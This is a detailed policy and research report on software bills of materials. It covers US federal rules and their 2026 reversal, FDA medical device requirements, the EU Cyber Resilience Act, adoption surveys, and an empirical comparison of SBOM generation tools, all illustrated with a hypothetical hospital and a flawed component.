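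The drafters had little evidence for their estimate of how much time SBOMs would take. The government had no way to track which contracts involved information technology, so they assumed that 75% of its roughly 94,000 contractors had at least one such contract. They allowed each of these 70,526 contractors, about two-thirds of them small businesses, 80 hours a year for SBOMs. The total of 5.6 million hours was more than half of the paperwork time they expected from the whole rule. An average of 80 hours seems low for a clause that covered every program a contractor used in its work, although a small firm with good tools might need much less.

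They also wrote that the rule's information-sharing and incident-reporting requirements were "material to eligibility and payment under Government contracts". This matters because a false statement can create liability under the False Claims Act only if it could influence the government's decision to pay. The law firm Holland & Knight (2023) called the wording a "not-so-subtle reference" to cases in which courts had accepted implied certification, the theory that a company certifies, by sending an invoice, that it has met the contract's material terms.

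*Proposed FAR Rules Introduce New Compliance Obligations and False Claims Act Risks* (2023), a briefing from another firm, Perkins Coie, warned that the written statements required of bidders would create new liability. Those statements covered incident reports and subcontracts but not the accuracy of SBOMs, so a contractor that delivered a careless SBOM would have risked liability mainly through implied certification. Even then, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the government could not have made the SBOM requirement material merely by labeling it a condition of payment.

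The three agencies had not settled several of the trade associations' objections. They asked the public how they should collect SBOMs, what protection the information needed, and how resellers and owners of old software would cope. They also asked whether the government or the contractor should watch the listed components for new flaws, a question NTIA's volunteers had put aside in 2019.

The rule then stalled. The agencies extended the comment period by two months, to February 2, 2024 (Federal Register, 2023). In July 2024, the news service Inside Cybersecurity reported that they were aiming to publish the final rule that December (Sara Friedman, 2024, *FAR Council lines up December release of first two rulemakings*). They missed that date, and the rule was still on the regulatory agenda published in September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

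A later agenda set a September 2026 target for the final rule, but it had not appeared when the law firm Morgan Lewis wrote *Cybersecurity Rules, GSA Fraud Referrals, and the Army's Janus Program* (2026) that month. Morgan Lewis describes the agenda entry as covering incident reports, without mentioning SBOMs, and cautions that the final rule may differ from the proposal. The final rule may therefore omit the SBOM clause.

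Attestations were not added to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) either. A companion proposal in the Federal Register (2023), published on the same day, set security standards for federal information systems but expressly did not implement M-22-18. A separate case, FAR Case 2023-002, was meant to put attestations into contracts. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine writes in *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* that the case has been open since 2023 and may never go forward. To remove a FAR clause, the government normally has to propose a new rule and consider public comments. Without such a clause, the attestation requirement depended on two memoranda, which OMB could withdraw by issuing another.

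### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, days before leaving office, Biden tried to strengthen the system with Executive Order 14144. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the order directed CISA to "centrally verify" that attestation forms were complete and to notify vendors and agencies of any deficiencies. It also directed CISA, NIST and OMB to propose contract terms requiring vendors to provide attestations.

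President Trump removed these instructions in June 2025 with Executive Order 14306. In the accompanying fact sheet, the White House criticized Biden's order for "micromanaging" technical decisions that departments and agencies were better able to make. Trump left Executive Order 14028 and both memoranda in place, so agencies still had to collect attestations for seven more months, but CISA was no longer instructed to verify them.

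On January 23, 2026, OMB withdrew both memoranda. M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), made agency heads responsible for deciding how to check the security of their agency's software and hardware.

| Subject | M-22-18 and M-23-16 | M-26-05 |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Agencies must obtain one before using the software | Agencies may ask for one |
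| CISA's standard form | OMB encourages agencies to use it | Agencies may use it |
| SBOM | Agencies may require one in a solicitation | Agencies may require one in a contract |
| SBOM format | One that the minimum elements accept | Agencies decide, with CISA's draft minimum elements as a reference |
| SBOMs that other agencies already hold | Agencies must consider accepting them | No provision |
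| Inventory | Agencies must list their software | Agencies must list their software and hardware |

This made attestations optional but changed little for SBOMs, because agencies had always been free to decide whether to require them. Vought's wording is even slightly more useful to a buyer in one respect, because he suggested contract terms requiring a producer to provide a "current" SBOM "upon request". Under such terms, the hospital could ask for a new list when a flaw in packfold became public. For cloud software, he advised agencies to ask for an SBOM of the live system that customers use.

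The bigger loss is uniformity. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that agencies may now design their own SBOM templates, which could make it harder to search many SBOMs at once.

Individual programmes can still require SBOMs from their contractors. Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) advised companies interested in Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, that they would need bills of materials with component-level documentation throughout their supply chains.

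### Compliance and security

Vought justified the withdrawal by writing that M-22-18 had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He cited no data on costs or software security. OMB should have had some figures, since M-23-16 required it to start counting plans, extensions and waivers at each agency by June 2024. These counts could have shown how many products fell short of the required practices, but not whether attestation reduced break-ins. There was also little time to find out, because the deadline for most software had passed only about 16 months before Vought withdrew the rules.

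His criticism is strongest against the attestations. Producers wrote them about themselves, often for a whole product line, and agencies did not have to check whether they were true. Biden's plan for central verification would not have solved this, because a complete form can still be false. For a company that already followed the practices, the requirement only added another form to sign. Even the 2023 acquisition rule included a warning about paperwork, stating that where incident-reporting rules conflict or overlap, "companies may focus more on compliance than on security".

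However, "accounting" poorly describes what producers had to attest to. NIST's practices covered how companies build software and control access to it, including access to build systems like the one the SolarWinds intruders had entered. A company that did not follow the practices needed a plan to start, and the False Claims Act discouraged it from falsely claiming that it did. The criticism fits SBOMs even less well, because neither memorandum required any company to supply one.

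Vought also complained that the old policy neglected insecure hardware. M-22-18 covered firmware and products containing software, but not the security of hardware as such. OMB could have added hardware rules without dropping the ones for software. Only weeks earlier, in memorandum M-26-04, it had told agencies to ask for documents about AI models, so it was not opposed to documentation in general.

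The new policy may even mean more paperwork for companies that sell to several agencies. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* warns that they will have to follow each agency's requirements separately instead of relying on a single federal framework. Some agencies were using modified versions of CISA's form before the withdrawal, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects there may be more. A company that can truthfully sign CISA's version may not be able to sign another agency's, so Alder's lawyers and engineers would have to check each one.

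## Laws and standards that require an SBOM outright

Some producers need an SBOM whatever OMB decides. US law requires one for medical devices that can connect to the internet, and European Union law will soon require one for most software and connected products. At least one US defence programme asks for SBOMs in its contracts, and the payment card industry requires a component inventory without calling it an SBOM.

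### Medical devices

Congress added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on December 29, 2022, and it took effect 90 days later. It requires manufacturers to provide an SBOM when they ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell a "cyber device". The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines this as a device that contains software, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), applies the definition so broadly that a USB port is enough, even if only a service technician ever uses it.

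The manufacturer must provide an SBOM "including commercial, open-source, and off-the-shelf software components". The statute doesn't specify a file format or how many layers of components the SBOM must cover. The FDA recommends a machine-readable list with the baseline fields that NTIA's volunteers agreed on, and it considers a robust SBOM to include the components inside other components. It also asks for whether anyone still maintains each component and when support for it will end, neither of which is in the minimum elements.

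Suppose an infusion pump contains packfold 1.8. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should list packfold and tell the FDA about the known flaw, including how the manufacturer discovered it, what harm it could cause, and what has been done to control the risk. A reviewer can then compare the component list with the manufacturer's account of the dangers.

The law requires the manufacturer to give the SBOM to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, in practice the FDA. It does not require the manufacturer to publish the SBOM or share it with hospitals. The FDA recommends that manufacturers make SBOMs available to users "on a continuous basis", but its guidance is not binding.

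A missing SBOM can keep the FDA from starting its review of a device. Won and Shapiro (2023), in *It's the Law Now*, wrote that on October 1, 2023, section 524B would become part of the "refuse to accept" checklist, which FDA staff use to turn away incomplete submissions. More recently, the security consultancy Blue Goat Cyber has written that missing statutory information can put a submission on hold during technical screening. Either way, the manufacturer cannot sell the device in the meantime.

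The FDA can also reject a device for poor security. Its guidance gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. The FDA might ask for more test data. If the data were inadequate, it would probably find that the software was not equivalent to a product already on the market, and the manufacturer could not sell it on the basis of equivalence.

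Section 524B does not require an SBOM for every medical device. A device already on sale needs one only when its manufacturer makes a change that requires a new submission. The change need not involve software, so even a new sterilisation method triggers the requirement if it needs a submission. Some low-risk devices never need a submission, so section 524B does not apply to them. The FDA also lets a manufacturer that cannot supply SBOM information explain why. The statute has no such exception, so an explanation might excuse a missing detail but probably not the lack of an SBOM.

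The FDA has less leverage once a device is on the market. In its guidance, the FDA says that breaking section 524B's rules on secure processes and updates is a prohibited act, but it doesn't say this about the SBOM clause. That clause also doesn't mention keeping the SBOM up to date, although the FDA recommends it.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

From December 11, 2027, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require manufacturers to have an SBOM for most "products with digital elements" they sell in the EU, from password managers to baby monitors. Alder Software would need one for WardPlan. The act generally covers open-source software only if its producer makes money from it, so the Packfold Project's volunteers would not need an SBOM for packfold. It covers online services only where a product depends on them and the product's manufacturer is responsible for them, so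 Alder might avoid the requirement by offering WardPlan only as a website.

Manufacturers must identify and document a product's vulnerabilities and components, "including by drawing up a software bill of materials". The SBOM must be "in a commonly used and machine-readable format" and cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies of the products".

This is the same depth that NTIA accepted in 2021 and CISA abandoned in 2026, so Alder could leave packfold out of its SBOM. That would be unwise, because the act also bars products with known exploitable vulnerabilities from the market and requires manufacturers to fix flaws without delay. Alder could not reliably meet either requirement without knowing about packfold. The act allows but does not require the European Commission to specify the SBOM's format and elements.

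Alder would keep the SBOM with its technical documentation for at least ten years. National market surveillance authorities, which monitor products on sale, could demand the SBOM if they needed it to check compliance, but they would have to give reasons for the request. For some higher-risk products, an outside assessor also examines the technical documentation.

Unlike US regulators under section 524B, the authorities may also collect SBOMs for a whole category of products to study how much the EU depends on particular components, especially open-source ones. They would share only anonymised, combined figures with their counterparts in other countries. Such a study might show that most routers on sale contain the same component maintained by two volunteers, which nobody could learn from one manufacturer's SBOM.

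Manufacturers do not have to publish their SBOMs. If they choose to share one with users, they must tell them where to find it.

Manufacturers assess ordinary products themselves, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE marking, which indicates that a product meets EU rules. No official looks at the SBOM before the product goes on sale. This process resembles OMB's attestations more than the FDA's review, but it applies regardless of who the buyer is, and an authority can ask for the evidence. A manufacturer that learns its product or processes break the rules must correct the problem, or withdraw or recall the product.

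The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced that the act's reporting duties took effect on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer must now send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. These duties cover products already on sale, whereas the SBOM duty will cover older products only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them from December 2027 onwards.

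So for the next year, manufacturers must report exploited flaws in components they don't yet have to list. The 24-hour deadline runs from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the flaw, so a company that doesn't know its product contains packfold may report late without breaking the rule.

The technical standards for complying with the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) are running late. In July, the Commission proposed giving the drafters two more months, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). The main deadline is still December 11, 2027, according to the law firm Morrison & Foerster's *Old Products, New Obligations* (September 2026).

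### Defence contracts

M-26-05 allows US agencies to require SBOMs, and the Pentagon had already set much broader requirements for its Golden Dome missile defence programme. According to Greenberg Traurig, a July 2025 memo from the Pentagon's acting chief information officer set 18 cybersecurity requirements for the programme. Vendors must provide a complete bill of materials for hardware, software, firmware, microelectronics, chemicals and raw materials, identify suppliers throughout the chain, and ensure that components are genuine.

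Suppliers deliver these lists to the buyer under their contracts. In October 2025, Greenberg Traurig wrote that SBOM requirements had "not been widely rolled out in solicitations". A later official could drop the Golden Dome requirement as easily as OMB dropped its memoranda, but contracts already signed would keep their terms until the parties changed them.

### Payment card software

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a private rulebook for organisations that handle card data. Card companies and banks enforce it through contracts. The rule on components, reproduced in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.3.2*, calls for an inventory of "bespoke and custom software" and the third-party components inside it, to help organisations find flaws and install fixes. The rule was a recommended practice until March 31, 2025, and has been compulsory since.

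According to the accounting firm BDO, the standard defines bespoke software as software that another company writes to an organisation's specifications, and custom software as software that the organisation writes for its own use. If the hospital hires a developer to build a web page where visitors pay for parking by card, the hospital, as the software's user, must keep the inventory. The rule doesn't cover off-the-shelf products such as WardPlan.

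The requirement never uses the term SBOM. Anchore, which sells SBOM tools, acknowledges this but calls SBOMs the industry's consensus method of complying. Slides on the website of the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, recommend SBOMs for tracking dependencies. A well-kept spreadsheet could presumably satisfy an assessor too. The standard also lets an organisation use another method if it can show that attackers cannot exploit known vulnerabilities in the third-party components.

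### The duties compared

| Question | Medical devices (section 524B) | Cyber Resilience Act | US defence contracts | Payment card standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How binding is it? | Required by law | Required by law | Required by contract | Required by contract |
| What triggers the duty? | An application to sell a cyber device in the US | Placing a product with digital elements on the EU market | A contract that includes the requirement | Use of bespoke or custom software by an organisation that handles card data |
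| What must the list cover? | Commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components, with no stated depth | At least the top-level dependencies | For Golden Dome, all software, hardware and materials | The software and its third-party components |
| Who receives it? | The FDA | Authorities, on a reasoned request | The buyer | An assessor inspects it |
| Is it public? | No, but the FDA recommends sharing it with users | No, but manufacturers may share it | No | No |
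| What if it is missing? | The FDA can refuse to review the application | The manufacturer must correct the problem, or withdraw or recall the product | The supplier is in breach of contract | The organisation fails that requirement in its assessment |
| Where does it stand in December 2026? | In force since March 2023 | SBOM duty starts on December 11, 2027 | Few solicitations included it as of October 2025 | Compulsory since March 31, 2025 |

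### Why section 524B outlasted the memoranda

On February 3, 2026, eleven days after OMB withdrew its memoranda under the same president, the FDA reissued its cybersecurity guidance with the SBOM requirement intact. The FDA could have softened its recommendations, but it could not remove a requirement that Congress had written into law. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can exempt types of device from it, however, so an administration hostile to SBOMs could weaken the requirement without Congress.

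The approval process also makes the rule easier to enforce. Device manufacturers have to apply to the FDA anyway, and the agency already employs people to read the applications, so the SBOM is just one more item to review. OMB's policy depended on each agency asking for documents and finding staff to review them. An agency that enforced the attestation rule strictly might also have had to stop using software it relied on. The FDA doesn't have this problem because it doesn't rely on the devices it rejects, although patients may.

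Congress passed section 524B in the same month that it left section 6722 out of the defence bill. Section 6722 would have required a promise that there were no known vulnerabilities. Section 524B requires a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities, and updates to fix them, which a manufacturer can promise more safely. It also applies to only one industry, which was used to seeking approval, and some of its members had already exchanged SBOMs with hospitals in NTIA's trial. These differences may have mattered as much as the legal form. A proposal needs broad support to become law, so the laws that pass are likely to have fewer determined opponents.

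The Cyber Resilience Act is weaker evidence than section 524B that SBOM requirements will last, because manufacturers do not have to comply with its SBOM clause until December 2027 and EU lawmakers could still amend it. But both laws have the advantage of applying whether or not a buyer asks for an SBOM.

### What confidential delivery gives up

When a researcher announces the flaw in packfold, the hospital needs to know whether its infusion pumps contain it. The FDA may have the answer in its files, but section 524B does not require it to search them or warn anyone. The FDA's copy of the SBOM may also date from the manufacturer's application, several updates ago. Unless the manufacturer has chosen to share the SBOM, the hospital must write to its suppliers and wait for a reply, as organisations did with Log4j.

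The laws partly make up for this by giving manufacturers other duties. Section 524B requires them to monitor for flaws and provide updates. The Cyber Resilience Act requires them to warn affected users once they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and to publish details of flaws after releasing a fix. Under both laws, the hospital depends on the manufacturer to notice the problem. With its own copy of the SBOM, it could disconnect the pumps from the network on the first day.

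Confidentiality also makes errors harder to find. If only a regulator can see the SBOM, only the regulator can compare it with the software, and an EU authority may never ask for the file.

In return, manufacturers can keep their suppliers secret from competitors, which probably made the laws easier to pass. Buyers can still negotiate for a copy of the SBOM. The Cyber Resilience Act lets public and private buyers set stricter requirements for their own purchases, so a hospital in Germany could make a complete SBOM that lists packfold a condition of buying WardPlan. Alder could refuse to provide one, but after December 2027 the Act will require it to have an SBOM, so it could not plausibly say that none exists.

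## Who uses SBOMs, and how accurate they are

The laws give Alder Software a reason to write an SBOM for WardPlan, but the hospital benefits only if it receives the list and somebody searches it when a flaw becomes public. Surveys often combine these steps or measure only whether an organisation plans to write an SBOM, and far more organisations have such plans than use SBOMs.

### From plans to use

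The best-known figure for SBOM adoption comes from a survey by the Linux Foundation, the open-source organisation that hosts SPDX. The foundation launched the survey in June 2021, a month after Executive Order 14028, and published the results in January 2022. *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials* (Xia, Bi and colleagues, 2023) reports the survey's finding that 90% of the organisations "have started or are planning their SBOM journey", which would include those that only had plans.

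Only 54% were already working on SBOMs. Just 18% had a practice covering the whole enterprise, according to *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security*, a review of 40 studies by O'Donoghue, Hastings and colleagues (2025). People who repeat the 90% figure also tend to omit the word "planning", as Xia and colleagues do later in the same paper. Reports of the sample size differ too. Xia and colleagues give 412 organisations, while *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives 341.

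The Linux Foundation also forecast that 78% of organisations would use SBOMs in 2022 and 88% in 2023, according to *BOMs Away! Inside the Minds of Stakeholders* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2024). Xia and colleagues describe the forecast as growth of 66% and then 13%, which implies that about 47% of organisations were using SBOMs at the time of the survey.

People who worked with SBOMs were less positive. In 2022 Xia and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners at 13 organisations, turned the interviewees' remarks into statements, and asked 65 practitioners in 15 countries whether they agreed. About 86% agreed that the benefits of SBOMs outweigh the costs, but most also agreed that third-party components come without SBOMs and that organisations do not generate them for all their software. Xia and colleagues concluded that SBOMs "are not widely adopted" and that hardly anyone checks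 the data. They had excluded 27 people who were unfamiliar with SBOMs, so these answers came from better-informed practitioners.

Stalnaker and colleagues surveyed 138 people and interviewed eight of them. Respondents included SBOM specialists, contributors to important open-source projects, AI developers, engineers of systems such as robots and vehicles, and lawyers. Their answers pointed to 12 challenges, including disagreement over what an SBOM should contain, poor tools, and the difficulty of keeping a list current and verifying it. According to O'Donoghue and colleagues, 31 of the 138 respondents (22%) read SBOMs, 20 of them weekly. The share among ordinary developers is presumably lower, because the researchers recruited partly through SBOM mailing lists and SBOM-related projects.

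Counts of public projects avoid the problem that people who answer a survey may not be representative. Stalnaker and colleagues cite a study of more than 24,000 C and C++ projects on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, that found recognisable SBOMs in fewer than ten. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe another search of GitHub that identified 186 projects adopting SBOMs, somewhat under half of which had an SBOM that was easy to find. These counts are weak evidence about commercial software, whose producers may keep their SBOMs private.

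The newest figures come from *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, based on responses from 334 organisations at the end of 2025.

| Step | What organisations reported |
|---|---|
| Starting | 78% had begun to adopt SBOMs, but 44% were still at the pilot or limited stage |
| Producing widely | 25% had adopted SBOMs broadly across their products, and another 9% had a mature, automated process |
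| Receiving | 39% never and 39% rarely received an SBOM with off-the-shelf software, and 2% always did |
| Using | 44% saw a moderate gap and 23% a significant gap between generating SBOMs and using them, and 7% had closed it |

So the proportion that had started on SBOMs reached the Linux Foundation's forecast for 2022 about three years late, and only if pilots are counted. Also, 78% rarely or never received an SBOM with software they bought, the same percentage as had started on SBOMs. CyberScoop likewise reports that most software providers don't supply SBOMs and most organisations don't demand them.

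Buyers are partly responsible for this. Only 10% of ENISA's respondents made SBOMs mandatory in their supplier contracts, although 37% occasionally included such terms. Where suppliers did send an SBOM, it was often less detailed than the buyer wanted. 24% of organisations needed a list of components at every level, but only 14% received one. When ENISA asked who mainly used SBOMs, 34% named security teams, 34% named developers, and only 5% named procurement.

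The wider economy probably does worse than these figures suggest. More than 80% of the respondents were companies that the Cyber Resilience Act directly affects, and about two-thirds had over 250 employees. About a quarter of the smallest companies had a mature process, compared with 6% of large ones, possibly because many of the microenterprises that answered sell SBOM tools or services.

### Federal agencies and the Log4j test

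There is little public evidence on how well US agencies can use SBOMs. Stalnaker and colleagues mention a survey in which Defense Department officials in different roles valued SBOMs differently. That finding shows what officials want from an SBOM, but not whether their staff can search one.

The most direct evidence concerns the Log4j flaw. FedScoop's *DHS board* reported that none of the nearly 80 organisations the Cyber Safety Review Board canvassed, including many federal agencies, had used software inventories to find it. Sara Friedman's *Cyber Safety Review Board report proposes additional work to make ‘SBOM’ functional* (2022) quotes a slightly narrower statement from the Board, which said that it spoke with groups representing organisations that used SBOMs and that "none reported having leveraged them" for this purpose. The Board may therefore not have asked every agency it spoke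 to about SBOMs.

The Board's interviews provide no evidence that organisations with SBOMs responded faster to Log4j, which is still the usual example of why organisations need them. The interviews do not show that SBOMs are useless either, since in December 2021 the minimum elements were five months old and, according to FedScoop, some organisations had no SBOMs at all.

The case that good SBOMs would have helped is stronger. The Cyber Safety Review Board records that one company saw a surge of scanning for vulnerable machines less than two hours after the flaw became public. CISA later gave civilian agencies two weeks to address the flaw. The Log4j volunteers had released a fix on December 10, but researchers found more flaws, which led to further fixes on December 14, 18 and 28. An organisation without an inventory had to track every copy by hand through all four releases. Even so, an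 SBOM that listed only top-level components, as the 2021 minimum allowed, would often have missed Log4j.

The other evidence that SBOMs are useful is mostly opinion. O'Donoghue and colleagues cite a study in which 17 experts rated SBOMs 4.2 out of 5 on average for protecting against supply-chain attacks, but the rating does not measure how quickly anyone found a flaw. One practitioner whom Xia and colleagues interviewed said that a company with an SBOM would know immediately whether a new flaw affected it, "if the SBOM is accurate".

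### Testing six tools

Wang and colleagues, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, ran the largest recent test of that condition. They collected 3,287 popular GitHub projects, split fairly evenly between C/C++, Java and Python. They chose six of the 302 tools recommended by the groups behind SPDX and CycloneDX, requiring each to be free, actively maintained and able to handle all three languages. The six were cdxgen, ort, scancode, syft, GitHub's gh-sbom and Microsoft's sbom-tool.

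They ran the October 2024 version of each tool on every project, using its recommended settings, and repeated this a year later with the October 2025 versions. The two rounds produced 55,444 SBOMs, which they judged in three ways.

**Compliance** is the share of listed components for which a tool filled in a given field. All six tools scored 100% on the fields that SPDX and CycloneDX make mandatory, but these mostly describe the document, such as its format and version. Wang and colleagues call these perfect scores an "illusion of completeness". The tools filled in the fields that describe components much less often. In 2024, gh-sbom and ort never named a supplier. Ort gave a version for 80% of components in C/C++ projects but only 25% in Java projects. A hospital looking for packfold 1.8 needs the component's version.

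Their standard was slightly stricter than US policy because they added licence and copyright to the 2021 minimum elements. A missing licence did not violate the US minimum at the time, but it would under the 2026 revision.

**Consistency** is how far two tools agree about the same project. Suppose one tool lists 40 components, another lists 60, and 10 appear on both lists. A common way to measure the overlap is to divide the 10 shared components by the 90 different components on the two lists (40 + 60 − 10), which gives 11%. Wang and colleagues instead divide by the length of the longer list, which gives 10 out of 60, or 17%. They then average the results across projects.

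Their formula gives a score as high as or higher than the other method, because the longer list cannot contain more components than the two lists combined. If two equally long lists scored 10% on it, the tools would agree on only about 5% of all the components they named. But a low score does not always mean that the tools contradict each other. If all 40 components on the shorter list also appeared on the longer list of 60, both methods would give 67%, and the tool with the longer list might have searched more deeply.

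The actual scores were far below that. In 2024, average agreement across all pairs of tools was 7.8% for C/C++, 12.8% for Java and 10.1% for Python. Scancode lowered these averages because it often listed only the project itself, but leaving it out raises them only to about 10%, 16% and 13%. Some pairs did much better. For example, syft and cdxgen agreed on 64% of components in Java projects.

The result also depends on what counts as the same component. Wang and colleagues required matching names and enough agreement on the version and package URL, a standard identifier such as the one in packfold's entry. When they accepted any two entries with the same name, agreement between ort and sbom-tool on C/C++ projects rose from 3% to 76%, so these tools had mostly found the same components but described them differently. But for most other pairs, the looser rule changed the score by less than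 five percentage points.

**Accuracy** is how well a list matches what is in the software. To measure it, Wang and colleagues needed lists they could trust, so they made their own for 100 small Python projects. They read the files in which developers declare their components, followed the import statements in the code, and looked up suppliers and licences in official sources. Two of them independently checked every entry. The final reference list has 660 components.

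They then calculated each tool's precision and recall. Precision is the share of the components the tool listed that are on the reference list. Recall is the share of components on the reference list that the tool found. If a project had 50 components and a tool listed 60, of which 30 were right, the tool's precision would be 50% and its recall 60%.

| Tool | Precision, 2024 | Precision, 2025 | Recall, 2024 | Recall, 2025 |
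|---|---|---|---|---|
| gh-sbom | 73.8% | 71.9% | 58.5% | 61.6% |
| cdxgen | 29.8% | 35.7% | 43.0% | 33.3% |
| syft | 17.7% | 11.5% | 12.4% | 13.9% |
| sbom-tool | 14.5% | 1.1% | 24.4% | 0.2% |
| ort | 12.0% | 6.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% |
| scancode | No matches | 1.0% | No matches | Below 0.1% |

The best tool, gh-sbom, missed about four in ten components. It also produced usable SBOMs for only 36 of the 100 projects in 2024 and 60 in 2025, because it relies on a GitHub feature that some projects switch off. With so many components missing, finding packfold in a list is still useful, but the hospital can conclude very little from not finding it. The tools were even less accurate on licences, and none got more than 19% of them right in 2024.

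Parts of this test were harsher than what a commercial producer would experience. The tools scanned source code, which stated no version for about three-quarters of the components on the reference list. For those components, Wang and colleagues marked a tool as correct only if it left the version blank, so a tool that looked up a likely version was marked wrong. The reference list also focused on components that were evident from the project, so correctly finding a less evident one may have lowered a tool's precision score.

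Alder would be in a better position because its systems can record the version of each component while it builds WardPlan. ENISA found that 39% of organisations produce their SBOMs during the build. Those SBOMs may well be more accurate than the ones Wang and colleagues tested, though ENISA did not check their accuracy.

### Why the tools disagree

Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the standards. SPDX and CycloneDX do not make clear how many levels of components a list should cover, so one tool stops at the components a developer chose and another includes the components inside them. They also leave unclear whether a list for a Python project should cover any JavaScript it contains. Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026), in *Poking Around in the Dark*, question whether people even agree on what belongs in an SBOM. If they don't, two tools can both work as designed and still produce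 different lists.

Most of the tools also rely heavily on files in which developers declare components, and do little to check the code itself. Python developers usually declare components in a file called requirements.txt, and a tool may overlook them if a project uses install.txt instead. Inconsistent names also cause problems, as when programmers install a popular image-processing component as "opencv-python" but refer to it in their code as "cv2". C and C++ have no common system for packaging components, which helps explain why agreement was lowest for those languages.

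Looking up component information online fills some gaps but introduces errors from the sources. For example, PyPI, the main index of Python components, may return no licence for elasticsearch, although its web page clearly states one.

The choice of format can also change an SBOM's contents. gh-sbom uses different data sources for SPDX and CycloneDX. Its agreement with syft on C/C++ projects was 32% in SPDX and 9% in CycloneDX. NTIA expected programs to convert one format into the other, but conversion doesn't help if the tool collects different data for each.

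Hashes were also inconsistent, though they should be the least ambiguous field. In two projects, the tools ort and sbom-tool gave different hashes for what looked like the same file, apparently because they identify files differently. Similar difficulties had led NTIA to leave hashes out of its 2021 minimum elements.

Other comparisons had similar results. Stalnaker and colleagues describe an earlier test in which six tools missed much of the dependency tree of Java programs. In 2024 Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute held a "Plugfest", in which participants wrote SBOMs for the same set of products. Chase, Christey Coley and Zuk, of the non-profit research organisation MITRE, looked briefly at the results and found that the SBOMs often differed significantly, even in the number of components. They wrote their paper, *Considerations for Managing Challenges in Software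 Bill of Materials (SBOM) Data Normalization* (2026), under contract to the FDA.

Chase and colleagues mainly discuss how to match different names for the same component, which hospital staff did by hand in NTIA's trial. The US vulnerability database uses an identifier called CPE, which a component usually receives only after someone has found a flaw in it. Until then, packfold might have only its package URL. When the flaw becomes public and the database lists packfold under a new CPE, the hospital's software has to match that CPE to the package URL. Free tools can translate between the two, but Chase and colleagues expect people to keep resolving some matches by hand.

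They advise device manufacturers to keep a central record of the correct name for each component and supplier, along with every other name in use. Some companies have begun trying artificial intelligence for this work, but it makes false matches and misses real ones, so staff still have to review the results.

### After a year, and the case for requiring SBOMs early

In the October 2025 repeat, average agreement between tools was 6.8% for C/C++, 8.7% for Java and 8.4% for Python. These averages were slightly lower than the year before, but Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant change. Agreement between some pairs of tools changed much more. Gh-sbom and cdxgen agreed on 47% of components in Python projects, up from 33%, while agreement between syft and cdxgen on Java projects fell from 64% to 34%.

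Even between the 2024 and 2025 versions of the same tool, only about half the components matched on average. A company that updates its tool could therefore see about half of a product's component list change, although the product is the same.

In 2025, Microsoft's sbom-tool named a supplier for 94% of components in Python projects, up from 62%, but its recall on the 100 checked projects fell from 24% to 0.2%. A customer who checked only whether the supplier field was filled in would have thought the tool had improved. The drop in recall is puzzling because, across all the Python projects, the tool's new lists still shared 65% of their components with its old ones. A change in how the tool handles small projects might explain it, but Wang and colleagues do not identify the cause.

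Trade associations had complained that SBOM tools were too immature for a mandate, and the Atlantic Council had replied that wider use would improve quality. These results show that the associations were right about the state of the tools. More than three years after the executive order, popular tools still left out information that the minimum elements called for and disagreed about most of what they found.

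The one-year repeat also counts against the simplest form of the reply. More companies were preparing for SBOM requirements that year, but the tools did not get noticeably better. Use can improve a list only if someone notices a mistake and tells a person who can fix it. Most of ENISA's respondents rarely or never received SBOMs with the software they bought, so they had few chances to report mistakes. Xia and colleagues had found in 2022 that even organisations with SBOMs seldom checked them. Perhaps the tools did not improve because too few people were using SBOMs in ways that would expose the tools' errors.

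The repeat is just as much a problem for the associations' argument that the tools needed more time, because the tools hardly improved in a year. Many of the disagreements are about what to list and how to name it. Toolmakers are unlikely to settle those questions by working separately, whether or not a law requires SBOMs.

Medical devices are a better test of use, because manufacturers must submit SBOMs and FDA staff can examine them. Chase and colleagues interviewed manufacturers, consultants and tool vendors, and report that tools have been "maturing rapidly". Some manufacturers work closely with their vendors to solve problems, and a vendor can then pass the fix on to all its customers. This is the process hoped for in the Atlantic Council's paper.

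The evidence is still weak because the people interviewed had helped build or buy the tools, and nobody measured the accuracy of the resulting SBOMs. Few manufacturers reported trouble with names. Chase and colleagues suggest this may be because the industry is still inexperienced, or because each company relies on a single tool. A single tool uses the same names every time, so its users may not notice a problem until they receive an SBOM from elsewhere.

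There is better evidence that requirements increase the number of SBOMs. In ENISA's survey, 43% of respondents said the Cyber Resilience Act had significantly accelerated their spending on SBOM tools and automation, and another 29% reported a moderate effect. ENISA estimates that 79% will reach the level the act requires by the time it fully applies in December 2027. That estimate looks optimistic, because only 57% expected to get there within 18 months, and 30% said they needed two years or more when the deadline was about two years away. For it to hold, most of that last group would have to finish just before the deadline.

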